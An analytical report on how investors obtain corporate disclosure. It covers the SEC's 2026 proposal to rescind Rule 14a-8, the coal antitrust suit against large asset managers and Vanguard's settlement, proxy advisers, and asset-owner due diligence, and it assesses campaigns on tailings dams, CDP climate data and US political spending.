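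When no neutral party rules on exclusions, a shareholder whose proposal is excluded has to sue. Six did so in 2026. AT&T and PepsiCo settled by putting the proposals on their ballots, and Axon Enterprise settled by making the political contribution disclosures the shareholder had requested. A Massachusetts court ordered BJ's to include a deforestation proposal from New York State's pension fund, while a court in Washington, D.C. refused to order Chubb and UnitedHealth to include the proposals they had excluded. Although four of the six shareholders won a place on the ballot or disclosure, litigation is realistic only for investors who can pay lawyers at short notice.

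The SEC's proposal of September 2026 would remove the federal right. The agency argues in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that the rule exceeds its statutory authority, requires it to decide questions of state law, and has held back states from developing their own rules. Gensler, then the SEC's chair, took the opposite view in *Statement On Proposed Amendments To Rule 14a-8* (2022) and wanted to narrow three of the grounds for exclusion. A petition on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance asks the SEC to consider milder changes first, such as having staff review only contested exclusions.

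An investor could still solicit votes with its own papers, but a second change would make that less useful. Shareholders often return a proxy, a form authorising the company to vote their shares. At present, a company can't use these proxies to vote against a proposal it left off its form if the proponent has solicited enough other shareholders. The amendment would allow this unless the shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. The SEC (2026) also wants to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, which investors file to publicise their arguments for a vote.

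These changes were still proposals when the SEC opened its 60-day comment period, and Westcott had predicted in August that any rule change would come too late for the 2027 annual meetings. Texas law gives some idea of what could follow, since it already lets companies require a proponent to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares for six months, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the shares. Dell adopted these terms after its shareholders approved its move to Texas in June 2026. A large pension fund could meet the dollar threshold, but soliciting holders of 67% of the shares at every company it targets would be far more expensive than filing under the federal rule.

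### What large managers may say in a meeting

An investor that owns more than 5% of a company must report the holding to the SEC. It must file the long Schedule 13D if it intends to influence control, but may file the shorter Schedule 13G if it is passive. The largest asset managers own more than 5% of thousands of companies, and they could hardly run index funds if they had to file and update a Schedule 13D for each one.

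In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor could lose the right to file the short-form ownership report, Schedule 13G, by pressuring management, for example by making its support for a director depend on a particular change. The investor may still explain its views and how they inform its votes. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest index fund managers, briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what they could say. They can still vote against a director after a meeting, but they risk losing the short form if they use that vote to bargain. Such bargaining is much of what makes engagement by a large shareholder effective.

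### The coal case and the departures from coalitions

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard under federal antitrust law, and two more states joined later. The states allege that the three managers used their combined stakes in coal producers to push them to cut output, which raised coal prices. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed the main antitrust claims to proceed. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* reports that he considered it relevant that the managers had joined Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM), whose members commit to cutting emissions. He also cited votes against coal company directors for failing to disclose climate risks adequately.

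At that stage the judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the managers colluded. But the ruling lets a plaintiff use votes on disclosure as evidence of an agreement to limit output. A cautious manager deciding whether to join a coalition then has to consider the risk of years of litigation as well as the few hours spent on a letter.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Under the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), it promises that for five years it will not submit shareholder proposals, nominate directors, solicit votes or urge any company to take particular steps to cut emissions. It must also leave PRI and stay out of organisations such as NZAM, Ceres and Climate Action 100+. It must tell the company at or before the start of each meeting that its support for directors doesn't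 depend on anything discussed. It may not pressure a company to act by selling shares or threatening to. In *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights singles out this last promise, which rules out selling as a means of pressure when the other terms already rule out many ways of pressing a company while holding its shares.

The agreement still lets Vanguard raise governance topics that it believes protect long-term value, including the disclosure of material risks "as required by the Securities and Exchange Commission". While the SEC requires a report, Vanguard can clearly ask a company for it. If the requirement ends, Vanguard would have to argue that the request still counts as a governance topic, and its lawyers may prefer that it not ask.

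BlackRock and State Street chose to keep fighting the lawsuit. In November 2026 the judge narrowed the case but kept claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought on behalf of electricity consumers (Jarvis 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

Large American managers had begun leaving coalitions well before the suit. Vanguard left NZAM in December 2022. In February 2024, JPMorgan's asset management arm and State Street left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. BlackRock left NZAM in January 2025, and NZAM suspended its activities days later. Political pressure was already strong by then, so fear of lawsuits may explain many of these exits. But Climate Action 100+ had also moved in 2023 from asking mainly for disclosure to asking companies to carry out plans for cutting emissions, and State Street said the new requirements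 conflicted with its independence in voting. The coalition might have kept more members if it had stuck to disclosure.

### Proxy advisers

Officials have also acted against proxy advisers. In December 2025, the White House issued an order in which it accused them of using "substantial power to advance and prioritize radical politically-motivated agendas", and JPMorgan and Wells Fargo then reduced their reliance on the advisers, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026). Several states have passed laws that require extra disclosures when an adviser recommends voting against management. Federal courts have blocked Texas, Indiana and Kansas from enforcing their laws against ISS and Glass Lewis, which are also challenging a law in Kentucky.

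Smaller advisers without an injunction have had to comply. As You Sow, which files shareholder proposals and runs a voting service, told subscribers in 2025 that it would temporarily vote with management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas. This meant recommending votes against proposals like those it files.

Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) notes that proxy advisers' advice is still associated with large differences in voting results. This is partly because advisers and investors read the same proposals and independently reach the same view. But if the advisers become cautious, a small fund with no governance staff loses its easiest way to support a disclosure request.

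### Support for environmental and social proposals

Average support for ESG shareholder proposals has fallen by almost two-thirds since 2021. The voting averages below come from Morningstar, including Stewart (2026) in *Sustainability* and Stewart (2025) in *ESG Shareholder Resolutions*. The ISS figures come from Westcott. "Anti-ESG" filers are conservative groups that oppose or doubt companies' environmental and social commitments. Their proposals get very few votes, which lowers the overall average.

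| Year | All environmental and social proposals | Excluding anti-ESG filers | Share that ISS supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33% | – | 68% |
| 2024 | 16% | 20% | 43% |
| 2025 | 13% | 17% | 10% |
| 2026 | 12% | 18% | 13% |

The slight recovery in the third column is weak evidence that investors have changed their minds. The 2026 figure covers fewer than 100 proposals, compared with more than 300 in 2024, and Westcott finds that proponents had dropped weaker topics and softened their requests. If proponents had filed the same proposals as in 2024, support might well have kept falling.

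The decline is also mostly American. Stewart looked at proposals that at least 30% of a company's independent shareholders supported. In 2025, 20 US managers backed an average of 31% of these, while 18 European managers backed 91%. Support for environmental and social proposals in general fell most sharply at BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, according to Net Zero Investor's *Top US managers dampen market support for shareholder resolutions*. A coalition with many European signatories can therefore still lose a vote badly at a US company.

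Low support can also keep proponents from trying again. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal for three years if an earlier one on substantially the same subject received less than 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second or 25% the third. A proposal that got the 2026 average of 12% each year could be excluded after two votes, and one that got 18% after three.

### The case against the coalitions

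Critics' first objection concerns fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the interests of the people whose money one manages. In their view, a manager who uses a retired teacher's shares to advance a climate policy is using her property for somebody else's cause, when she invested to earn a return. The states accuse BlackRock of doing this with funds it had sold as devoted purely to shareholder value. In January 2025, a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees by letting BlackRock's climate goals influence its retirement plan. He later awarded no damages because the employees had not proved a loss.

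The coalitions reply that climate change, unsafe dams and similar hazards threaten returns, and that a manager can't price a risk a company won't describe. This is a good answer when they are asking for disclosure, because a report usually costs a company little compared with its value, and any shareholder can use it, including one who thinks the risk is exaggerated. The answer is weaker when a universal owner asks one company to accept lower profits to benefit the owner's other holdings. Vanguard's settlement rules out that reasoning by defining investors' financial interests as the best long-term returns in each fund.

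The second charge is collusion. Critics argue that asset managers with large stakes in competing companies should not agree on what those companies must do, just as the companies themselves should not. In 2024, Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee called Climate Action 100+ part of a "climate cartel". ESG Dive reports that Texas's attorney general accuses BlackRock and State Street of "anticompetitive schemes that hurt American energy". The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026) presents the settlement with Vanguard as protecting the coal industry and empowering investors.

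Climate Action 100+ answers that each member makes its own investment and voting decisions. BlackRock says it makes no sense to accuse it of investing in companies in order to harm them, but a shareholder in every coal producer could gain from higher prices even if each one sold less. A coalition's legal risk depends partly on what it asks for. If competitors publish their future production plans, they can use them to coordinate, and the states allege that the managers sought future output data. Past emissions and safety inspection results are much less useful for fixing prices. Coalitions that ask only for such facts should be safer, though they may still have to defend a lawsuit to prove it.

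The critics' last objection is that coalitions make policy without a vote. Legislators may have considered and rejected a disclosure rule, or an elected administration may have repealed one. If managers then use other people's savings to impose the same rule, they have overturned a democratic decision, and voters can't remove them. This objection is strongest after a repeal, when investors ask for what the government has just decided not to require.

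Defenders answer that investors can still ask for disclosure after a duty to publish is repealed, and that a board can refuse an advisory proposal. Critics doubt that a board is free to refuse when three managers may together hold a fifth of the shares. That doubt was reasonable in 2021, when average support for such proposals was 33%. Support has since fallen to 12%, the three managers seldom vote in favour, and boards routinely refuse.

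Both sides say they want savers to have more control over the votes. Vanguard has agreed to try to offer a choice of voting policies by June 2027 to investors in funds that hold at least half of the US shares its settlement covers. One of the choices must be to vote as management recommends, so giving savers more control could reduce support for disclosure requests as easily as increase it.

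## How asset-owner due diligence passes the demand on

An asset owner can make a manager press companies for disclosure by treating that work as part of the job it pays for, without having to join a coalition or file a proposal. But the manager has to want the owner's money, and the request has to pass through several intermediaries before it reaches a company.

### From the owner's policy to the company

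Trustees begin with an investment policy that states the risks they want managers to deal with, and their staff turn it into questions for the firms that want the mandate. Many owners can start from a standard due diligence questionnaire (DDQ), such as PRI's *Responsible Investment DDQ for Listed Equity Investors*. Its questions include "How are ESG incidents involving investee companies managed?" and "How does your organisation assess the effectiveness of its stewardship activities?" Stewardship is the industry's word for voting and engagement. To answer the second question, the manager must describe two engagements from the past 12 months and judge how well they worked.

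A separate PRI questionnaire on stewardship covers how managers deal with the companies they invest in. The owner asks whether the manager sets clear expectations for companies and checks its priority companies against milestones, and then asks, "What measures does it take if progress is insufficient?" The manager must also explain any votes that departed from its own policy. A manager that has never asked a mining company about its dams will struggle to answer such questions about dam safety, so it has a reason to start asking.

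Neither form includes a question about whether companies publish any particular report. An owner that wants dam inspection results has to add its own, such as how many mining companies in the portfolio publish them and what the manager has done about the rest. PRI encourages owners to adapt the forms, but a manager with many clients may then have to answer many versions. SHARE's *University Asset Manager Questionnaire* (2024) came out of an effort by universities to agree on common questions, partly to spare managers this work.

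The owner then writes its terms into a contract. New York City's pension funds offer index managers an initial three-year contract, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Notice of Search for Equity Index Investment Management Products* (2026). Each quarter, the manager must certify that it followed the contract and the investment guidelines. The manager meets city staff about twice a year, and the city can withdraw money at any time without penalty.

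During the contract, the owner compares the manager's votes and meetings with what the manager promised. The Institutional Investors Group on Climate Change (IIGCC), a European investor network, has a questionnaire for this purpose. According to esg.guide, its questions are descriptive when the owner is choosing a manager and call for figures once the manager is in place. If the owner is dissatisfied with the answers, it can complain, lower the manager's rating or move its money elsewhere.

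### Private funds

An owner of listed shares can keep its votes even when it hires a manager, as New York City does, and it can read what the companies publish. But a pension fund that invests in a private equity fund is a limited partner, which supplies money while a general partner chooses and runs the investments. The limited partner has no vote at the companies, and they usually publish far less than listed ones, so what it learns depends mostly on its contract.

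An asset owner has the most bargaining power before it commits to a private equity fund, because the fund typically ties up money for about ten years. PRI's *Why do LPs request ESG provisions in fund terms?* describes how an investor can negotiate changes to the partnership agreement or obtain a side letter, a separate agreement between the general partner and that investor. PRI notes that the terms may include a right to sit out certain investments or a duty to report incidents. The Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), which represents these investors, recommends that general partners report possible breaches of their ESG policy and, according to PRI's guidance, that a committee of limited partners review serious incidents.

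Large investors have an advantage in these negotiations. IQ-EQ (2026), which provides services to fund managers, cites an ILPA survey in which 69% of large limited partners reported more negotiating leverage, compared with more than half of all limited partners.

A general partner that controls a company can order it to produce a report, which no index fund manager can do. But the report normally goes to the fund's investors in confidence. A pension fund may therefore use a side letter to get exactly the information it wants, even though none of the companies reports publicly.

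### Pension funds that acted over stewardship

In early 2025, The People's Pension, a large British workplace scheme, moved £28 billion of its roughly £32 billion from State Street to Amundi and Invesco (ESG Today's *UK Pension Fund Shifts Over $35 Billion to Amundi, Invesco*). Mark Condron, who chairs the trustees, said they had chosen to "prioritise sustainability, active stewardship, and long-term value creation" (Capital Brief's *UK's largest pension fund pulls £28b of assets from State Street*).

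In a case study that PRI published, the scheme says it gave stewardship considerable weight when it chose Amundi to manage £20 billion of developed-market shares, because stewardship is one of the main ways index managers differ. Amundi (2025) calls the firm's responsible investment commitments a key factor, but also credits its skill in building index portfolios and controlling risk.

At about the same time, the scheme and other asset owners published a joint statement on the climate stewardship they expect from managers. At its launch it had 26 signatories with £1.2 trillion in assets. Fund managers had asked for something like it at a workshop in 2023 because their clients' expectations differed. After losing the mandate, State Street said publicly that its business was growing and that it looked forward to continuing to manage the rest of the scheme's money, according to Chief Investment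 Officer's *UK Pension Replaces State Street With Invesco, Amundi for $35B Mandate*. Its reply gave no sign that it intended to vote or engage differently.

PFZW, the Dutch pension fund for healthcare workers, withdrew €14.5 billion from BlackRock in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg's *BlackRock Loses $17 Billion Mandate at Dutch Pension Fund* (2025) attributes the decision to concerns that BlackRock was not serving its clients' interests on climate risk. PFZW's main manager, PGGM, also mentioned BlackRock's voting record, according to Pension Policy International's *Dutch fund PFZW reduces BlackRock ties over clash on sustainability*.

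According to Bloomberg, BlackRock replied that PFZW had always voted its own shares. If so, the fund was objecting to how BlackRock voted for its other clients. That objection is sensible for a universal owner, since those votes carry far more weight than PFZW's own. But stewardship was only part of the reason PFZW dropped BlackRock, since the fund was also adopting a new strategy that gave equal weight to financial performance, risk and sustainability, and it dropped another manager, AQR, as well.

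A second Dutch fund, PME, ended a €5 billion BlackRock mandate in December 2025, also over climate risk. It expected its new arrangement to cost less as well (Chief Investment Officer's *PME Pensioenfonds Terminates $5.9B BlackRock Mandate*). BlackRock responded that it managed more than €350 billion for Dutch clients. It already offers clients a choice of voting policies and separate climate stewardship guidelines (ESG Today's *BlackRock, LGIM Lose 34 Billion in Mandates*). These options may keep some clients who want something different, but BlackRock can leave its votes for everyone else unchanged.

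New York City's review is more informative about how managers respond. Three of the city's pension systems required their 49 managers of listed shares and corporate bonds to submit decarbonization plans by June 2025. Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, found 46 of the plans adequate, according to his office's *Comptroller Lander Recommends Pension Boards Drop BlackRock, Fidelity, and PanAgora* (2025). He asked the trustees to seek new bids for $42.3 billion that BlackRock managed and to end mandates with Fidelity and PanAgora.

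Lander complained that BlackRock had stopped initiating talks on voting matters with US companies in which it held 5% or more. BlackRock said the SEC's new reporting guidance made this necessary, but Lander pointed out that State Street still did much more. He faulted PanAgora for asking companies only to disclose their emissions and not pressing them to cut emissions, though this approach might have satisfied an owner that wanted only disclosure.

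PanAgora submitted a stronger plan within three weeks, and Lander withdrew his recommendation against it. BlackRock had widened access to its climate stewardship policy during the review, though not enough to satisfy him. In December, trustees of one of the three systems, the New York City Employees' Retirement System, postponed a decision on BlackRock and Fidelity, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Statement from Comptroller Lander on Decision by Pension Board to Table Action* (2025). The threat worked on PanAgora, a small manager that could quickly rewrite its plan. Lander's statement came too early to show whether PanAgora then behaved differently in meetings with companies.

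Lander's successor, Mark Levine, still found BlackRock and Fidelity "insufficiently aligned" in 2026, ESG Today reported. In June the city invited bids to manage about $92 billion of index funds. BlackRock ran about $65 billion of this and State Street ran the rest. Levine's office said the contracts were due to expire and the bidding was unrelated to Lander's recommendation (Asianet Newsable's *BLK, STT In Focus*). Both firms may bid, and the city expects to keep evaluating managers until March 2027.

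### Effects on companies' disclosure

None of these accounts identifies a company that started or kept publishing a report because an asset owner had dropped or threatened its asset manager. The sums involved are small at any one company. Spread across developed stock markets, which are worth more than $70 trillion, the £20 billion that moved to Amundi would amount to less than 0.04% of the average company. A board would be unlikely to notice unless the move changed how a manager used all its clients' shares.

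Lander said his office had won "meaningful disclosures from Citi and JPMorgan" and had engaged with more than 100 companies on emissions targets. But the city's staff did that work without going through the managers.

The French study by Ilhan and colleagues is still the best statistical evidence that a demand placed on investors can reach companies, but it can't show whether questionnaires contributed.

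BlackRock's 5% threshold may allow a better test. Researchers could compare disclosure at US companies where BlackRock holds slightly more than 5% with disclosure at similar companies where it holds slightly less. If the companies above 5% cut back their reports sooner, that would be decent evidence that they had kept reporting because a manager was asking questions.

### Excluding companies directly

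A very large asset owner can invest without outside managers. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and does most of the investing itself. It publishes expectations for company boards on subjects such as climate change, human rights and tax, including what it wants companies to report. It can vote against directors who don't meet these expectations, and it publishes its votes five days before the annual meeting.

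The fund can also exclude a company. An independent Council on Ethics investigates and makes a recommendation, and Norges Bank's executive board decides and publishes the reasons. In 2020 the bank excluded Vale for severe environmental damage after repeated dam disasters. Other investors can read the Council's findings, so an exclusion may reveal information that the company would rather not publish.

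When the fund excludes a company, it loses its votes, as it would in any sale. Exclusion is also based on what a company makes or does, so a company would rarely be excluded just for reporting too little. Politicians can also change the rules. In November 2025, Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions pending a review, after the finance minister warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large technology companies.

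### Where the chain breaks

A manager can fill in a questionnaire without doing much for the owner. If it must give two examples of engagement, it will choose two that went well out of perhaps hundreds, just as the salesman in Milgrom's model reports the facts that most favor his product. A complete voting record leaves less room for selection, but staff at the pension fund have to read it, and many funds have few staff.

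The questionnaire may also come too late or count for too little. In New York's current search, consultants first draw up lists of suitable firms from industry databases, and only shortlisted firms receive the city's questionnaire. The scoring gives 40% to the organisation and 60% to investment management and decision-making. Neither category scores stewardship separately, so a manager with poor answers on stewardship could still win. The People's Pension gave stewardship much more weight, which probably affected the outcome more than the wording of its questions did.

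An index manager can't threaten to sell, and it also earns very little from each mandate. Large pension clients often pay between 0.01% and 0.05% a year, according to Asianet Newsable, so the $42.3 billion in Lander's recommendation would bring BlackRock roughly $4 million to $21 million a year, compared with total revenue of more than $20 billion in 2024. It would be odd for the firm to risk a lawsuit from a dozen states, or its right to file the SEC's short ownership form, to keep those fees. A threat to withdraw should matter more to a smaller manager that charges higher fees, and PanAgora's quick response is consistent with this.

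State law can stop an American public fund from asking. Since 2023, Florida has required those who invest its public funds and vote their shares to consider only "pecuniary" factors, those they expect to have a material effect on risk or return. A Florida fund could still ask about dam safety as a financial risk to the mining company. It would have trouble asking on behalf of villagers downstream, and a cautious official may not ask in either case. State pension plans also make very different demands of private funds, as Proskauer's *Navigating Sustainability Side Letter Clauses* explains, so a general partner may receive a side letter request from one investor that another investor opposes.

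Owners can use the same threat to make managers press companies less. A 2021 Texas law required state funds to divest from financial firms that the state's comptroller listed as boycotting energy companies. BlackRock was on the list, and in March 2024 the Texas Permanent School Fund announced that it would withdraw $8.5 billion from the firm. The comptroller took BlackRock off the list in June 2025, after it left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative and reduced its role in Climate Action 100+. Texas was also suing BlackRock by then, so the withdrawal may not have been decisive. Still, Texas got more of what it wanted from BlackRock than the Dutch funds or New York did.

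## Disclosure that investors obtained where no law required it

For years, investors have campaigned for three kinds of information that no general law required companies to publish: the condition of mine waste dams, climate data, and political spending in the United States. The dam campaign is the easiest to assess because investors asked fixed questions, set a deadline, and named the companies that didn't reply.

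### Twenty questions about every dam

Mines produce tailings, a waste of crushed rock and water that companies usually store behind dams. When Vale's dam at Brumadinho collapsed in January 2019, there was no global record of how many such dams existed or where they were. In April, the Church of England Pensions Board and the Swedish Council on Ethics, which advises Sweden's national pension funds, wrote to listed mining, oil and gas companies to find out. According to the Church of England Pensions Board (2019), 96 investors with $10.3 trillion in assets supported the letter. It asked each company to publish its answers on its website within 45 days, signed by the chief executive or board chair, and to say what it was doing about any question it couldn't answer.

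The letter contained 20 questions about each dam. Several covered basic facts: the dam's name, location, owner, age and height, whether it was still in use, and how much waste it held and would hold in five years. Others covered engineering, such as how the company had raised the dam, whether it was following the approved design, whether it had complete engineering records, who supervised the dam and when an independent expert had last reviewed it. The investors also asked for the dam's hazard category and the guideline used to assign it, and whether the company had a closure plan, had studied what a collapse would do downstream, and had considered more extreme weather. The most awkward question was whether the dam had ever failed to be certified as stable, or an independent engineer had ever had notable concerns about it, even if a later check had cleared it.

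Hochschild Mining (2025) was still updating its answers almost six years later. It listed 12 storage sites in Peru, Argentina and Brazil. It disclosed that a dam at its Ares mine had needed reinforcement in 2016, and that the company lacked full engineering records for two dams dating from about 1965 and 1986.

Twelve days after the first letter, *Urgent request for information concerning tailings dam management* (Matthews and Howchin, 2019) extended the deadline to 7 June and asked companies with no tailings to confirm that they had none. The Pensions Board counted the replies.

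| | Companies asked | Replied | Share of listed mining by market value | Replies from the 50 largest miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 655 | 202 (31%) | 50% | 29 |
| Late 2019 | 726 | 310 (43%) | 69% | 37 |
| January 2021 | – | – | 65% | 45 |

The figures for replies by market value are hard to reconcile. The percentage fell between late 2019 and January 2021 even though eight more of the largest miners had replied, and the Board's later history of the campaign gives it as 87%. Changes in share prices or in the list of companies might explain some of this. By any of these figures, large companies replied much more often than small ones.

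Investors kept up the pressure after the deadline. Claims Journal (2019) reported that they could review their stakes in companies that had not replied, and the coalition assigned investors to pursue those companies. The number of replies rose by about half between June and late 2019, though the list of companies had also grown.

The 43% reply rate is less poor than it sounds, because many of the companies had no dams. Of the 310 that had replied by late 2019, 179 said they had no tailings, 93 confirmed that they did, and 38 had yet to publish or wanted more time, according to the Church of England Pensions Board. About a third of the companies that had given a clear answer therefore had dams. If the same was true of the 416 companies that had not replied, about 140 of them had dams. The real number could be lower, because an oil company without dams had little reason to reply, or higher,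 because companies with bad dams had more to hide.

### What the answers revealed

*Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2021) compiled the answers of 107 companies into a database of 1,743 tailings storage sites. Companies reported past stability problems, ranging from minor to very serious, at 10% of the sites.

The rate was highest, at 18.3%, for active "upstream" dams, where the company builds each new section of wall partly on the waste already behind the dam. Engineers had argued for years over whether this design was inherently dangerous or only dangerous when built badly. Franks and colleagues found that active upstream dams were twice as likely to have had a problem as active downstream ones, which companies extend outwards, away from the waste. Differences in age, height, volume, earthquake risk, wind and rainfall did not explain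 the high rate, which persisted even in countries with strong governance. Before the campaign, nobody outside the companies had the data to make this comparison.

The answers also showed gaps in what companies knew. They had never formally studied the downstream effects of a collapse at 501 of the sites, 137 of them still active, and they lacked complete engineering records for 257 sites. They used 62 schemes to classify how bad a collapse would be, so the hazard ratings were hard to compare even though every company had answered the same question.

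Three of the paper's nine authors worked for the campaign, so they had an interest in showing that the request had produced something valuable, but the data are public and other researchers can check the analysis. The larger weakness is that companies reported on themselves. A careful company that records every crack may look worse than one that never inspects, and the companies with the worst dams may not have replied. *Climate Change is Rewriting the Hydroclimatic Operating Envelope of Mines*, which reuses the database, warns that companies' answers to the question on extreme weather are unaudited.

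The questionnaire might not have exposed the danger at Brumadinho. If Vale's stability certificates were fraudulent, as the SEC alleged, Vale could have given investors a reassuring answer and cited the certificates as support. An independent inspector would have to examine the dam to catch this.

### The tailings standard and its missing audits

Investors had already called for a safety standard with independent audits. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), a trade body for large miners, developed one with the UN Environment Programme and the investor network PRI. The two pension bodies represented PRI. The standard, called the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, came out in August 2020.

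The standard requires an independent safety review of each dam at least every ten years, or at least every five if a collapse would have "very high" or "extreme" consequences. For dams in those two categories, the mining company must also appoint an independent review board. The same contractor may not carry out consecutive reviews of a dam. These are serious checks, but the company chooses the reviewers, and the board reports to one of its executives. MiningWatch Canada, a campaign group, objects that the standard does not explicitly make safety the guiding principle.

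ICMM's members promised to bring their most dangerous dams up to the standard by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025. They missed both deadlines at many sites. Dodgson reports in *ICMM publishes report on members' collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM* that 67% of 836 sites fully met the standard in 2025. The share was over 80% in the two most dangerous categories and between 53% and 65% in the others.

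Modern Mining (2026) points out that these are the companies' own assessments. Their admission that a third of the sites fall short is more credible than their claim that the other two-thirds comply, because a company has little reason to invent a failure. ICMM's report gives only totals, so a reader interested in one company has to find that company's own disclosure.

The Global Tailings Management Institute is responsible for independent audits. Investors had hoped to open it by the end of 2021, but it launched in 2025. In April 2026, Engineering News' *GISTM gaining traction* still described its audits as coming soon, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes* reported that the institute's first chief executive spoke of appointing auditors as future work. Investors got a large amount of new information within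 months, but more than five years after the standard was published, they still had no independent audits against it.

Companies were also less willing to adopt the standard, which may require rebuilding a dam, than to answer 20 questions from their files. In December 2020, the coalition asked more than 300 mining companies to confirm that they would adopt it. In 2022, 183 still had not done so, according to the Church of England Pensions Board's *Investor Action to Target Companies Not Implementing Global Industry Standard on Tailings*. The Board said it would vote against board chairs. ArcelorMittal had published its dam data in 2019 but did not answer the later request.

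The Church of England Pensions Board's *Over half the mining sector by market capitalisation now committed to using* (2024) reports that 77 companies with 52% of the sector's market value had committed to the standard by January 2024. Another 126, with 35% of the value, had either not formally responded or used a different standard. Size alone doesn't explain who held out. The Board describes the 126 as smaller companies, but its figures give them an average value of about $5.0 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for the 53 companies outside ICMM that had committed. Ownership may also matter, because outside shareholders can't outvote a controlling owner. The companies the Board named in 2022 included Saudi Arabia's national mining company and Southern Copper, which belongs to Grupo México.

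### CDP's climate questionnaire

CDP has asked companies about climate change since the early 2000s. When 35 investors first sent its questionnaire to the world's 500 largest listed companies, fewer than half answered in full. By 2010, about four in five of the 500 largest answered, as did about 70% of the S&P 500. This is high coverage for a voluntary request, but it took most of a decade to reach, and these companies already had sustainability staff.

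CDP's later totals are harder to interpret. By 2023 it counted more than 20,000 companies a year, but many were suppliers whose large customers had asked them to respond, so a growing total can reflect pressure from buyers as much as from shareholders. Companies have also been able to respond to investors without making their responses public, so a response rate overstates what an outsider can learn.

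A company that returns the questionnaire may also leave out the most useful information. In *Voluntary Disclosures of Emissions by US Firms* (2013), Elizabeth Stanny examined S&P 500 companies' answers from 2006 to 2008 and found that many did not give their emissions or explain how they had calculated them. She suggests that these companies disclosed just enough to avoid scrutiny.

The biggest gaps in disclosure are in emissions from a company's suppliers and from customers' use of its products, which the company has to estimate. Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll's *Harmonizing Corporate Carbon Footprints* (2021) found that the corporate reports of 56 technology companies omitted about half of their total emissions. Some companies had reported emissions to CDP that they left out of their own reports. They therefore disclosed more through CDP's questionnaire than they would otherwise have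 published, though they still left out whole categories of emissions.

CDP asks companies whether an outside party has verified their emissions figures and gives credit for verification in its scores, but it also accepts unverified figures. Verifiers usually check only the emissions that the company chose to count. An investor comparing two companies may learn more from the emissions each left out than from their reported totals.

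CDP's questionnaire was still voluntary in 2025 and 2026, but companies' answers increasingly overlapped with information they had to prepare for regulators. CDP aligned its climate questions with the International Sustainability Standards Board's standard in 2024, and some governments now base their rules on that standard. A company that collects figures to comply with these rules can send them to CDP with little extra work, so a high response rate in 2026 is weaker evidence of investor influence than the same rate was in 2010.

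### Political spending in the United States

The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they didn't coordinate with candidates. Investors and law professors then asked the SEC to make listed companies disclose their political spending. In December 2015, Congress barred the agency from using its budget to complete such a rule, and later spending laws repeated the ban.

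Shareholders had started asking companies directly to disclose their political spending several years before *Citizens United*. The Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit, supplies a model proposal that shareholders can use to ask a company to publish its political payments and its policy for making them. Shareholders often withdraw the proposal if the company agrees. The group also produces the CPA-Zicklin Index with the Zicklin Center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, scoring companies on disclosure, policies and board oversight. According to Mondaq's *Political spending transparency from Russell 1000 companies* (2022), the index began in 2011 with the S&P 100, expanded to the S&P 500 in 2015, and in 2022 added the rest of the Russell 1000, which covers about 1,000 large US companies.

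*Political Spending* (2025) reports that the number of S&P 500 companies scoring at least 90% on the CPA-Zicklin Index of political disclosure rose from 28 in 2015 to 112 in 2025. The increase from 103 in 2024 suggests that the political backlash against ESG had not reversed the trend. Carroll, Pahlic and Freed (2025), in *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure*, say this group is only a little over 22% of the S&P 500 companies evaluated. The share is about four in five (391 companies) under the looser standard of full or partial disclosure used in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

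Some of the rise since 2015 may come from changes in the S&P 500's membership, but researchers can follow the 318 companies that have been in the index throughout. The center also has a stake in the results because it promotes the policies that earn companies points.

Companies outside the S&P 500 disclose much less about their political spending. *Benchmarking Corporate Political Spending Practices & Disclosure* (Morrison, 2025) reports a significant gap between 494 S&P 500 companies and 489 others in the Russell 1000, with little change among the others since 2024. This suggests that large companies' example is not enough to persuade the rest.

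Companies' omissions matter more here than in the dam campaign. National Law Review's *New report calls out corporate political disclosure basement dwellers*, which covers an early edition of the index, reports that fewer than half of companies disclosed anything about their trade association dues and fewer than a third disclosed anything about gifts to "social welfare" non-profits, which can spend money on politics without naming their donors. Outsiders can check what a company reports about direct contributions, because candidates and party committees generally have to report them too. Companies were least willing to disclose the payments that outsiders had no other way to find.

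Shareholders still won some disclosures in 2026, after SEC staff stopped ruling on most requests to exclude proposals. Six companies left the center's proposal off their ballots, but one agreed to carry out part of it after a shareholder sued. Another company said it would exclude the proposal, changed its mind, and then carried out most of it before its annual meeting.

### Which companies answered

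| | Mine waste dams | CDP climate questionnaire | US political spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information requested | 20 answers per dam | Emissions, risks and plans | Payments, policies and oversight |
| Coverage among large companies | 45 of the 50 largest listed miners | About four in five of the 500 largest companies in 2010 | 391 S&P 500 companies, at least in part |
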